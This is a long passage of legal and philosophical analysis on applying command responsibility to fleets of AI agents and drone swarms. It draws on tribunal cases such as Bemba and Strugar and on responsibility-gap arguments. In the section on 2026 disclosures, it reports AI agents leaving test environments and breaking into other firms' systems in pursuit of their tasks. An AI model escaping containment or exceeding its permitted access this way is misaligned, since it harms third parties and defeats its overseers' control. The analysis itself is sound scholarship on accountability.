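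### Whether knowing a rate is enough

An operator may have no warning about any particular agent but still know how often his agents do harm. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something harmful on a given day. If the agents fail independently, the chance that none does harm that day is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful act is 63%. Over three days, that chance rises to 95%. The chance of 30 days without a harmful act is about one in ten trillion.

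The person in charge can be practically certain that one of his agents will do harm this month without knowing which agent, on which day or to whom. If a harmful act by an agent can count as a crime, the question is whether he knows that a crime is about to be committed.

A prosecutor could compare the person in charge to someone who puts one poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf, not knowing who will buy it but knowing that somebody probably will. The defence could compare him to a general with 10,000 soldiers, who knows that in a long war at least one of them will almost certainly commit a crime. If that knowledge were enough, every general would have a guilty mind from his first day in command. The military commission that convicted Yamashita thought it "absurd" to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, and the ICTY judges quoted the commission in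 Čelebići.

On actual knowledge, the defence has the better argument. The tribunals' statutes refer to a subordinate who "was about to commit" a crime, which suggests a particular event rather than a long-run average. But the comparison with the general is imperfect, because some crime is probably unavoidable in any large army, while the company has measured a fault in its own product and may be able to fix it.

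The prosecution's case is stronger under the "had reason to know" standard. In December 1991, forces under General Pavle Strugar, which had shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik before, unlawfully shelled it again while attacking the nearby hill of Srđ. The trial judges found that Strugar had reason to know of a real risk that this would happen, but thought the law required at least a "substantial likelihood". According to the IRMCT digest, the appeal judges ruled in 2008 that this threshold was too high. Information is sufficient if it alerts a superior to the risk of crimes and is alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

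A company that knows its fleet does harm about once a day is therefore very likely on notice of that kind of harm. The ruling gives no figure below which a risk stops being alarming, and the seriousness of the harm should presumably matter. If one harmful act in a thousand kills someone, the fleet has about a 3% chance of causing a death in a month and a 31% chance in a year. On the reasoning in Krnojelac, knowing that minor harm is almost certain is not enough to put the company on notice of deaths, so a court would have to ask whether the 3% monthly risk of a death called for further inquiry. That risk almost certainly did call for inquiry if the company knew the figure.

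If knowing a rate of harm counts as notice, most people who run large fleets of agents will have notice of some risk. The knowledge element would then be of little use in distinguishing the guilty from the innocent, and responsibility would depend almost entirely on what they did about the risk.

The 63% figure also depends on the agents failing independently, which they may not do if they interact. In each row below, an agent does harm on one day in 10,000 on average, but the pattern of failures differs.

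| How the agents fail | Chance of harm on a given day | Chance within 30 days | Harmful acts when it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 63% | Almost 100% | Usually one or two |
| In groups of 100 that fail together | 1% | 26% | Usually 100 |
| All 10,000 together | 0.01% | 0.3% | 10,000 |

The fleet averages one harmful act a day in every row. An engineer who knows only the rate for a single agent cannot tell whether to expect a small accident on most days or a disaster about once every 27 years.

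Interaction can also change the rate itself. It gave the agents that Ashery and colleagues studied a bias they had not shown at first, while Doug's warning made Mira more careful. Tests of single agents can therefore make a group look either safer or more dangerous than it is. An operator usually needs information about the group to have reason to expect emergent harm. In case B, this might be a report that the listing agents had begun to copy from one another.

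### What the 2026 disclosures changed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left a controlled environment during cyber security testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. *AI liability enters the real world*, a commentary by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, notes that no human had directly instructed the agent to do this and that it was pursuing its assigned objective. *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (Stan, 2026) reported in early August that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and breached other organizations.

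OpenAI called its incident unprecedented. The next operator whose agent breaks into another firm can no longer plausibly claim it was unforeseeable that a capable agent might leave the environment he put it in or enter someone else's systems to help with its task. This will matter in negligence claims, where Penningtons Manches Cooper expects judges to ask what was foreseeable.

Whether the disclosures would put someone on notice under command responsibility depends on whose model his agents use. OpenAI and Anthropic learned something about their own models, much as Krnojelac learned about his own guards. A customer who runs the same model with similar permissions is in nearly the same position. A company that uses a different developer's model has learned mainly about the general state of the technology, which is probably not enough for notice under the reasoning in Bagilishema. Buchan and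 Tsagourias count press reports as a warning, but they mean reports about the commander's own weapon.

The disclosures also warn of only one kind of harm. An owner in case C could have read every account of the break-ins without learning that thousands of agents might overload a prescription service by resending their requests. News that the same tip had already brought down another service would have been a much better warning.

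The "had reason to know" standard can put a careful company at a disadvantage, because testing its agents and recording what they do wrong creates evidence that it was on notice. A company that never tests has no such records, and under Čelebići its failure to test doesn't meet the standard unless it was deliberate. The 2026 disclosures may make it easier to prove that the failure was deliberate. If managers read that a model had broken into other firms, had the means to test their own copies and decided not to, a prosecutor could argue that they deliberately avoided finding out.

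## Failure to prevent or punish

A superior who knows or should know of his subordinates' crimes must do something about them. In case B, a manager who learns that the fleet is deleting files in use could switch it off, take away its permission to delete, warn the clients, or do nothing. A court applying command responsibility would ask whether he took the necessary and reasonable measures at that point.

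### When each duty begins

Article 28 requires a superior to prevent crimes, to repress them, and to submit the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution. According to rulings collected by Case Matrix Network, the pre-trial judges in the Bemba case tied these duties to the time before, during and after a crime. The statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals mention only preventing and punishing, and judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal treated stopping a crime in progress as part of preventing it.

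| Duty | When it begins | With soldiers | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | When the superior knows or should know that a crime is coming | Forbid the attack, or remove violent soldiers | Tighten the composition rule, or withdraw a permission |
| Repress | Once crimes are under way, and it continues afterwards | Order a halt, and discipline the culprits | Switch off or isolate the agents |
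| Submit to the authorities | After a crime | Report the culprits to a prosecutor | Report the people involved, since no court can try an agent |

A superior cannot choose among these duties. Punishing the culprits does not excuse him for knowingly letting a crime happen. By analogy, a manager who watched the fleet prepare to erase a hospital's records without intervening would not be excused by a thorough investigation the following week.

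In the case of Pavle Strugar, whose forces shelled Dubrovnik, the trial judges held that a commander who sees a clear prospect of a crime must at least investigate, even if he is not certain it will happen.

Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* criticizes the ICC's judges for blurring the duty to repress crimes with the duty to submit them to a proper court. Armies and armed groups often charge men suspected of horrific violence with minor offences such as disobeying orders. In Amnesty's view, such charges may help to repress crimes, but they do not fulfil the second duty.

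### What counts as enough

The tribunals call a measure necessary if it is appropriate for carrying out the duty and shows that the superior genuinely tried. It is reasonable if it lies within his material powers, which may be wider than his formal authority. Judges decide case by case which measures were necessary and reasonable, treating this as a question of evidence. In the Orić case, the trial judges added that the success of a superior's measures is some evidence that he did enough.

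Vague instructions may not be enough. The Rwanda tribunal's trial judges found that Matthieu Ngirumpatse had authority over the Interahamwe militia in Kigali during the 1994 genocide, and that he needed to tell its members unequivocally to stop massacring Tutsi civilians. Instead he urged them to "opt for the path of security" and said that thieves should stop stealing. A manager in case B who knew about the deletions and only told the agents to take care with client data would have done something similar. The comparison would be stronger if he could have withdrawn their permission to delete files.

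Reporting a crime can be enough to meet a commander's duty to punish it, as General Hadžihasanović's appeal shows. On 5 August 1993, his soldiers murdered a prisoner, Mladen Havranek, and mistreated six others in a furniture salon in the Bosnian town of Bugojno. A military disciplinary body punished the culprits with at most 60 days' detention. According to ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for the Case of Hadžihasanović and Kubura* (2008), the appeal judges agreed with the trial judges that this was too little for murder. But a police report showed that the local public prosecutor had discussed the killing with European observers two weeks later, so the army might well have reported it to him. The appeal judges held that reporting the crime to the prosecutor, together with the disciplinary punishment, was sufficient, and they reversed this part of the conviction.

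The ICTY Appeals Chamber upheld Enver Hadžihasanović's conviction over crimes at the Zenica music school. He had received alarming information from outside the responsible brigade but made no genuine effort to have the allegations investigated. An investigation would have identified the culprits.

Under other rulings, a superior who reports a crime to the authorities has not done enough if he knows that they are not functioning or will hold a sham investigation. He is not responsible for their failure if it happens for reasons he did not know about and could not anticipate. An operator who reports a dangerous fault to his agents' developer could rely on similar reasoning if only the developer can fix it, but not if he knew that nobody read the reports or if he could have switched off the agents while he waited.

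### The Bemba case

Jean-Pierre Bemba commanded the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC) from the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002, he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, suppress a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and pillaged.

Bemba responded to the reports of crimes by setting up an inquiry, giving a speech to the troops and meeting Patassé and the United Nations representative. An MLC court-martial tried soldiers for pillaging. Later he sent two fact-finding missions and wrote to the United Nations representative and to the president of a human rights federation. The trial judges found these measures inadequate and thought he had mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. In March 2016, they convicted him, as a commander, of murder, rape and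 pillage. He received 18 years in prison, according to a comment on the debate site ICC Forum.

The Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) held that many of the criminal acts lay outside the charges, so it ended the proceedings on them. On the remaining acts, it found that the trial judges had made seven serious errors in deciding that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures.

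The majority thought one of these errors was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. A witness had testified that the MLC's investigators depended on the Central African authorities for access, movement and contact with civilians. The trial judges had also ignored Bemba's uncontested claim that he had written to the country's prime minister to ask for an international inquiry.

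The majority also warned against judging a commander in hindsight, because anyone can list measures he might have taken, and he will find such a list very hard to disprove. A trial court must therefore identify the concrete measures that a reasonably diligent commander in his position would have taken. He need not take every conceivable measure, and he may consider the effect on his military operations and choose the least disruptive one, as long as he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes.

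The majority also refused to count Bemba's failure to move troops away from civilians against him, because the prosecution had not told him before the trial that it would rely on this measure. He said that, with notice, he would have argued that moving them was not feasible or would have put lives at risk from friendly fire. The majority added that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might be adequate against 20, and that the trial judges had never estimated how many crimes his troops had committed.

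The trial judges had also blamed Bemba for what his inquiries failed to achieve. The majority held that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must leave it free to do its work. The commander is responsible for its shortcomings only if they were serious, he knew of them, someone could have corrected them, and he had the authority to do so. Bemba's wish to protect the MLC's reputation did not make his measures less adequate, since a commander can stop crimes and improve his army's image at the same time.

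Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański dissented. *Leila Sadat on Bemba Gombo Reversal* (2018) reports that they accused the majority of selectively re-examining the evidence without justification, and that they reviewed it much more extensively themselves. The majority answered that appeal judges must overturn any factual finding they can reasonably call into doubt.

Many critics thought the majority had asked too little of Bemba. One expert in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* wrote that the words "all" and "necessary" in Article 28 call for high expectations, but that the majority set the bar "quite low". In *Weakening Command Responsibility Doctrine?*, Amann finds the acquittal inconsistent with the heavy burden people accept when they take authority over those permitted to kill.

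The objection about distance seems right. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* points out that the trial judges had considered Bemba's location when they found that he controlled his troops. The majority conceded that the obstacles had not completely prevented him from investigating, but did not explain in detail which measures those obstacles ruled out. Even Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji, who voted to acquit, wrote separately that distance is one circumstance among others and does not by itself protect a commander.

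The majority's warning about hindsight is more persuasive. Amnesty International agreed that the trial judges had relied on hypothetical measures when they should have examined the specific failures the prosecution alleged. It thought this error would have been a better basis for the acquittal than distance or motives.

### Supervising agents from far away or at machine speed

Physical distance matters less for software than it did for Bemba's inquiries. An engineer can often read an agent's messages and switch it off just as quickly from another continent. Bemba's stronger point was that his investigators needed other people's cooperation. A company whose agents run on a client's servers may have the same problem if its engineers cannot inspect the agents without the client's permission.

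Speed is a greater obstacle. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a commander who learns that an autonomous weapon is about to commit a crime must have it recoded, or deactivated if recoding is not enough, but they accept that he may not have time. They suggest that he may even have to warn the enemy if the weapon is inside an enemy network and out of contact.

The operator's most important measures are therefore often those he could have taken earlier. In the earlier version of case A, he needed 25 seconds to stop the swarm but had only 20. A rule that made the drones wait 30 seconds after a first identification would have given him five seconds to spare. A prosecutor who followed the Bemba majority would have to name this measure before trial and show that it was available and that a reasonably diligent commander would have adopted it, knowing what the operator knew at the time. The defence might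 answer that an air-defence vehicle can destroy several drones in 30 seconds.

The majority's rule about the least disruptive measure is harder to apply when every measure only reduces the risk. Suppose the earlier team of three drones, with independent errors, meets 100 civilian trucks and 100 military trucks in a month. If any one drone can trigger an attack, the team wrongly attacks about 27 civilian trucks. If all three must agree, it lets about 27 military trucks escape. If two must agree, it wrongly attacks about three civilian trucks and lets about three military trucks escape.

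Even if the wrongful attacks count as crimes, it is unclear whether the two-drone rule is enough. It prevents most of them with little loss of military effectiveness, but the commander can still expect about three a month. The judges in Bemba did not specify how large a reduction counts as prevention. Trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal were stricter in General Bizimungu's case in 2011. They held that a commander cannot simply put military considerations ahead of civilian lives, even in a desperate situation.

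A superior might also delegate supervision to another program. If a company's monitoring agent misses the deletions in case B, the manager could argue that under Bemba he answers only for serious shortcomings that he knew of and could correct. But the Bemba majority had a reason to protect a human inquiry from its commander's interference. The company has no similar reason to leave a monitoring program alone, so a court could fairly expect the manager to test it and keep checking it.

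### Punishing a machine

The duty to punish is the hardest to apply to AI agents. A superior whose soldiers are suspected of a crime must at least investigate it or have it investigated, and must report it if he cannot punish the culprits himself. He need not impose the punishment personally.

Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the broader word "repress" in Article 28. The Bemba trial judges defined it with phrases such as "put down", "restrain" and "keep or hold back", which could describe things done to a machine. They argue that if a design flaw leads a weapon to commit a crime, the commander must have the flaw corrected or withdraw the weapon until it can be corrected.

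Spadaro replies that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon can hardly serve any of the usual purposes of punishment, which she lists as retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. She also argues that nobody can ever punish a machine or refer it to a prosecutor. She concludes that nobody has the material ability that effective control requires, so a person and a weapon cannot be superior and subordinate.

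This conclusion goes too far. Under the Čelebići test, a person who can reliably prevent a weapon's attacks does not also need to be able to punish it. She also seems wrong about incapacitation, since a switched-off weapon cannot attack anyone. But retribution and deterrence do not apply to machines, and a rule requiring commanders to correct faults mainly serves to prevent further crimes.

Suppose the commander in case A learns of the swarm's attack on the ambulances, does nothing, and the war ends the next day. If soldiers had deliberately attacked the ambulances, he would be guilty of failing to punish the soldiers even though no further crime followed. But the swarm will never fly again, so correcting its fault would protect nobody. Buchan and Tsagourias's approach might still make him liable for leaving the fault in place, but it is hard to see what purpose this would serve.

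Correcting a decentralized group may mean leaving alone the agent that appears to be at fault. If each of 50 drones has a 1% chance of making a doubtful identification during a mission, the chance that at least one does so is 39.5%. Removing the drone that made the mistake last time lowers this only to 38.9%. The commander would do better to change how the drones influence one another.

The duty to punish still applies in full to people. After the attack on the ambulances, the commander has to find out whether an operator deliberately caused it. He may need the drones' records for this, so immediately wiping and reprogramming the drones is a poor way to carry out his duty.

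Courts have disagreed about whether commanders can be held responsible for failing to punish crimes committed before they took command. On 11 April 1994, about a week before Bizimungu became the army's chief of staff, Rwandan soldiers and militiamen killed about 2,400 Tutsi civilians at Nyanza Hill. The trial judges found that he had reason to know of the killings and could have punished the killers. They reluctantly acquitted him on this point because of an ICTY ruling that a superior must have had control when the crime was committed. The appeal judges agreed in 2014. Trial judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone had taken the opposite view.

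Buchan and Tsagourias agree with the Sierra Leone judges, and argue that a new commander who learns of past crimes involving a weapon should have it reassessed, reprogrammed or withdrawn. The dispute matters less for machines than for soldiers, because a new commander who keeps using an unchanged weapon after learning of its fault can be liable for failing to prevent the next crime.

### Whether the failure caused the crime

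Article 28 requires that the crimes occur "as a result of" the superior's failure, but the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute has no such words, and the tribunal's judges held that the prosecution need not prove a causal link. A failure to punish comes after the crime and cannot have caused it. The Bemba pre-trial judges therefore applied the causation requirement only to the duty to prevent, and considered it enough that the superior's omission increased the risk of the crimes.

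Later judges disagreed on the test for causation. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, the trial judges said that the requirement is met if the crimes would not have happened "but for" the superior's failure, but that other standards are possible. One trial judge and the two dissenting appeal judges asked whether there was a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes. Judges Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, who voted to acquit, said that no causal link was needed.

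The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose a commander lets any one of three drones trigger an attack, and the team attacks a civilian truck. If the drones' errors are independent, all three are wrong in only 1 of every 271 such attacks. Requiring all three to agree would therefore have had a 99.6% chance (1 − 1/271) of preventing the attack. The table shows the results of the three tests for this failure to require agreement and for two variations.

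| What the commander failed to do | Chance that it would have prevented the attack | "But for" | High probability | Increased risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require all three to agree, with independent errors | 99.6% | Probably met | Met | Met |
| Require two to agree, with independent errors | 90% | Doubtful | Probably met | Met |
| Require all three to agree, when every error comes from a shared map | 0% | Not met | Not met | Not met |

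In the last row, the commander should have replaced the map. If a prosecutor blames him for an omission other than this one, the case will fail every test, even if the commander was careless in other ways.

Buchan and Tsagourias prefer to treat causation as part of effective control. They consider the causal link established if a commander could have prevented a crime, detected a malfunction and did not correct it. This approach makes causation simpler to prove, but it leaves the words "as a result of" with almost no separate meaning.

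It is harder to prove that a superior's failure to act caused the harm when the group would have done the same if any single agent had been removed. This difficulty does not protect a superior who controls the whole group, because the court can compare what the group did with what it would have done if he had acted. It matters much more when each superior controls only some of the agents, because the group might have done the same even if one superior had stopped his.

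Suppose four commanders each control five drones in an allied swarm of 20. The swarm attacks if 12 drones agree, and all 20 agree to attack a column of ambulances. If any one commander had grounded his five drones, the other 15 would still have attacked. On a "but for" test, none of the four caused the attack, even though any two of them together could have prevented it. The same reasoning applies to an owner who sent 500 of the requests in the earlier version of case C, because the service would still have faced 10,500 requests a minute when it could handle 10,000. The law of compensation has its own rules for contributions that overlap in this way.

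The commanders' answer is right only if the remaining 15 drones would have reached the same conclusion by themselves. They may not have, because drones in a swarm influence one another and one commander's drones may have started the chain of mistakes. Investigators could try to rerun the mission in a simulator. If the swarm attacked in 90 of 100 runs with that commander's drones and in 70 of 100 without them, his failure to ground them increased the risk, but nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt that grounding them would have prevented the attack.

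### How far back the duty to prevent reaches

Most of the useful measures against a fast, decentralized group come before its launch. They include designing its rules, testing it and limiting where it can operate. Buchan and Tsagourias expect a commander to make sure someone has tested and verified the weapon, protected it from tampering and programmed it to recognize protected targets. He does not have to find every defect, which would be nearly impossible in a large program. If he allows automatic updates, they say, he must exclude any that could make the weapon less able to comply with the law.

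Spadaro recommends similar precautions, but she bases them on a superior's duties towards human operators. The superior should ensure that operators know how the system works, how it may fail and how to deactivate it, and should decide how much automation a mission needs. She distinguishes these duties from the obligation under Additional Protocol I to take precautions when planning an attack. A State can be responsible for breaching that obligation, but the breach is not a crime under international law.

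The tribunals limit how far back criminal liability can go. In the Hadžihasanović and Halilović cases, the trial judges separated a commander's general duty to keep his troops trained, disciplined and informed of the law from his specific duty to prevent a crime that he knows or has reason to know is coming. A commander can be convicted only for breaching the specific duty, even though neglecting the general one makes crimes more likely. Neglect of the general duty can still be relevant as evidence, but fulfilling it does not excuse a commander who ignores a specific warning.

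In case A, failing to test the swarm would normally breach the general obligation. But if the swarm had already attacked dummy ambulances in an exercise, launching it among real ones without changing its rules could breach the specific obligation.

The ICC may be willing to consider earlier failures. In Bemba, the pre-trial judges included training in the law of war among the measures that help fulfil the duty to prevent, and the trial judges criticized Bemba for not remedying his troops' poor training before he sent them. A prosecutor could argue that testing a swarm is equivalent to training troops. However, the knowledge requirement in Article 28 would still apply. Even this broader reading probably doesn't cover an engineer or commander who skips a test a year before a war, with no particular crime in prospect.

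## Whether there is an accountability gap

If the commander in case A had no warning that his swarm might attack ambulances, he is probably not guilty of any crime, and in case C nobody had effective control of the agents. This alone does not show that anything is wrong, because courts should acquit people who have committed no crime. An accountability gap exists only if a serious wrong has occurred and nobody can properly be held responsible for it. Philosophers usually call this a responsibility gap, and they have argued since 2004 about whether machines that make their own decisions create one.

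### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds a man who burns down his house with a candle responsible for the fire, but holds the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. The user has control over an ordinary product because he knows from its instructions, written or generally understood, what it will do. A learning machine is different because it changes its own rules after the sale. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which makes him miss a meeting and causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

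Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The weapon has detected that they are surrendering, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow concludes that it would be unfair to hold the weapon's designers, the officer who sent it or the weapon itself responsible.

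Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if he had control over it and could foresee it.
2. The designers did not have this control and foresight, because the machine learned or decided for itself after it left their hands.
3. The person who used the machine did not have them either, for the same reason.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible.
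5. There are no other candidates.

If all five are true, nobody is responsible. Sparrow then argues that respect for the enemy in war requires someone to answer for each death, and that relatives are entitled to know who that is and the reasons for the death. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Matthias and Sparrow both accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it often does through taxes and insurance. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths in war, but he objects to weapons that would make this the normal result.

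*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019) adds the condition that there is a gap only if a human who had done what the machine did would have been responsible for it. This distinguishes a gap from a natural disaster such as a landslide, which can kill people without anyone being to blame. Sparrow's example meets the condition because his weapon had identified its victims as surrendering. Case A may not meet it, because the drones misidentified the ambulances as air-defence vehicles, and human soldiers who honestly made the same mistake would not be guilty of a war crime. By this definition, case A has no gap in criminal guilt, but it may have one in moral blame if human soldiers should have looked more carefully.

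### Guilt, blame, explanation and payment

Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look like a single problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide it into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns people's duty to prevent future harm. For harm caused by groups of AI agents, it helps to consider criminal guilt, moral blame, public explanation and compensation separately.

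In case B, the fleet erased patients' hospital records. If no court could convict anyone, there is a gap in criminal guilt, though a manager who cut the monitoring budget to save money might still deserve moral blame. If nobody at the company has to find out and say publicly why the fleet deleted the records, the patients lack an explanation, whether or not anyone is to blame. If nobody has to pay for their injuries, they lack compensation.

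Victims often receive an explanation or compensation without anyone being punished. After an air crash, investigators may publish a full explanation and an insurer may pay the families, although no one has committed a crime. Some relatives may still want to see someone punished. Himmelreich cites the philosopher John Danaher, who calls the absence of a suitable culprit in such cases a "retribution gap". Paying the relatives more does not close the gap, but the gap is a poor reason to convict someone who did nothing wrong.

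### Control over a risk

Sparrow argues that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that this has never been true of soldiers. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people, but he stayed on duty. Schieman holds Green fully to blame and also blames the leaders who kept him on duty, and thinks neither judgment weakens the other. By the same reasoning, a commander can be to blame for using a weapon he should have known was unfit, however independently it chose its targets.

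Schieman's example depends on warning signs. Himmelreich tries to show that a commander can be responsible without them, by disputing the premise that the user has no control. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in a similar situation it might have bombed a different column or none. But the commander does control whether an armed drone that might bomb someone is over the region.

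Himmelreich argues that control over the risk of harm is enough for responsibility. Suppose a killer has two victims and starts a machine that picks one of them at random. He does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. If the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue and a ranger dies, he has to explain why he took the risk, even if he was right to take it. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, as distinct from being blameworthy. He also thinks any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target.

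This is a good answer for moral responsibility and public explanation, but it is much less useful for establishing criminal guilt. A commander who knows only that his swarm might make a mistake lacks the intent or knowledge that the ICC normally requires. The answer also implies that two commanders who launch identical swarms in identical conditions have the same control, even if only one swarm hits an ambulance. Many people would accept that as a moral judgment, but a prosecutor has a case only against the commander whose swarm hit the ambulance.

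The argument has a further problem when several people contribute to one group. Himmelreich assumes that commanders' areas of control do not overlap, and he leaves collective decisions for later work. In the earlier example of an allied swarm under four commanders, any three of them supply enough drones for an attack. The risk would exist even if any one commander had not given the order, so by Himmelreich's definition no individual commander controls it, although the four together control it completely. Himmelreich notes that such cases are a known difficulty for definitions of this kind.

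One could repair the definition by saying that each commander controls how much he adds to the risk. That seems fair to the four commanders, who each supplied a quarter of the swarm, and it would make the firm in case C answerable for the 1,500 requests a minute that its agents sent to the prescription service. But an owner whose single agent sent one of the 11,000 requests would be answerable for almost nothing, and there may be thousands of such owners. Nobody would be answerable for the two-day failure as a whole.

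### Whether machines make the gap larger

Kevin Jon Heller accepts in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people without anyone being guilty. He points out that this already happens with human soldiers, since an honest mistake about a target is not a war crime even if it was grossly negligent. A bombardier is also not guilty if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a village. Heller thinks accountability gaps count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist.

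He also thinks that critics exaggerate the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of finding the responsible person when many people helped to build and use a weapon. Having more people involved can make it easier to find someone who knew of the danger. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who switched it on may not have known that this could happen, but the programmer who tested it did. The programmer could then be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime.

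Heller finds only one narrow gap specific to autonomous weapons and command responsibility. The gap arises when a person is guilty of a crime involving the weapon, nobody can identify that person, and he belongs to a group outside any chain of command. If the group is inside a chain of command, Heller thinks a court can hold its superior responsible for the crime without knowing which member committed it. He relies on a 2006 ruling in the Orić case, which is less secure support than he suggests because the appeal judges later left that question open.

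Heller's test is sensible, but it requires the number of mistakes as well as the rate. Suppose human crews mistakenly hit civilians in one attack out of 1,000, and drones in one out of 2,000. If armies carry out 1,000 attacks with human crews but 10,000 with drones, the number of mistaken attacks without a culprit rises from one to five, even though drones make mistakes half as often.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo doubts that the errors of humans and autonomous weapons systems (AWS) can be compared at all. There are no good statistics on how often human soldiers hit the wrong target, and armies mostly use AI together with people, so the errors of each feed into those of the other. Her example is Lavender, the Israeli system that recommends targets. According to one source in the press report she cites, staff spent about 20 seconds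 on each target, just to make sure that it was male. It is hard to say whether a wrong strike approved this way is a human or a machine error.

Bo agrees with Heller that an accountability gap already exists for mistakes in war, but does not think lawyers should accept it as inevitable. Even before AI, targeting was divided among several people. An analyst may believe that his commander pushed him into a low estimate of civilian deaths, while the commander believes that he acted on good information, so each can tell himself that he is not to blame. Bo expects prosecutions to shift from people who carry out attacks to people who fail to supervise them, and from intended harm to risks that people knew about or could foresee. She also warns against blaming whoever is closest to the machine. Investigators and courts still tended to focus on the pilot as automation took over more of the flying.

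Her approach is promising for cases A and B, where someone had the job of supervising the agents, although the ICC's present rules on intent would be an obstacle to much of it. It offers little in case C because nobody had a duty to supervise the network.

Heller's approach also weakens as a group loses its structure. He is right that leaderless harm is not unique to machines, since people die in crowd crushes and banks fail in panics without anyone having chosen the result. But his answer to the problem of many hands relies on someone having known about a defect, as the programmer knew about the uniforms. When the harm comes from how agents interact, there may be no defect in any one agent for a programmer to know about. In case A, a tester who had watched doubtful reports spread through the swarm could have known of the danger, but in case C nobody had tested the network as a whole.

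### Gaps that institutions choose

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that AI does not create accountability gaps by itself, and that any gap results from a "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Oktenli similarly argues that a human decision is missing from an attack because the designers did not require one. Filler thinks commanders must not use a system where they cannot understand how it will behave, and that those who authorize its use there anyway are to blame for the consequences. Faster weapons therefore move responsibility to earlier decisions about where they may operate and what they may attack.

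Filler's model is the captain of a warship. If the ship has a negligent collision while the captain is asleep in her cabin, the US Navy relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. An institution can decide in advance who will answer for a failure, and can end that person's career over it, without a criminal conviction and without proving intent or even much personal fault. A company could do the same by naming one manager who must explain whatever its fleet of agents does. That would close the gap in public explanation in case B, even if no prosecutor could charge the manager.

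Filler also distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, from accountability, which means that some person has to answer for that result. Good logs can provide evidence against a commander, but they don't remove the need for a commander who is accountable.

The argument is strongest where an institution made the relevant choice. The army in case A chose to launch a swarm, and the company in case B chose to let its fleet delete files without approval. No institution created the network in case C. If allowing the network counted as a choice by governments, so would almost every failure to prevent harm, and the argument would no longer help anyone find the responsible person.

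### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the matter with mathematics. They describe a mixed group of people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow from one member to another if the first can influence the second. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a total of 100%, to be divided among the individual members, and they set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division:

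1. **Attributability.** A member can have a share only if his action changed the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability.** A member's share cannot exceed the probability that he could have assigned to the outcome, given what he knew and did. Someone who could foresee a 30% chance of harm can bear at most 30% of the responsibility.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one member has a share above some minimum, so that the division does not give everyone a negligible amount.
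4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 100%.

Their theorem is that no division can satisfy all four if the group contains a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent, and the AI agents in such loops are sufficiently autonomous. Such a loop forms, for example, when a diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, a doctor reviews the treatment, and the diagnostic agent adapts to the doctor's response.

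The measure of autonomy is the product of two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The product is 0 if the agent does only what its supervisor approves, whatever it believes, or if it takes all its beliefs from its supervisor, however freely it acts. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in one of these mixed loops can foresee its outcome with a probability greater than 1 minus the lowest product among its AI agents.

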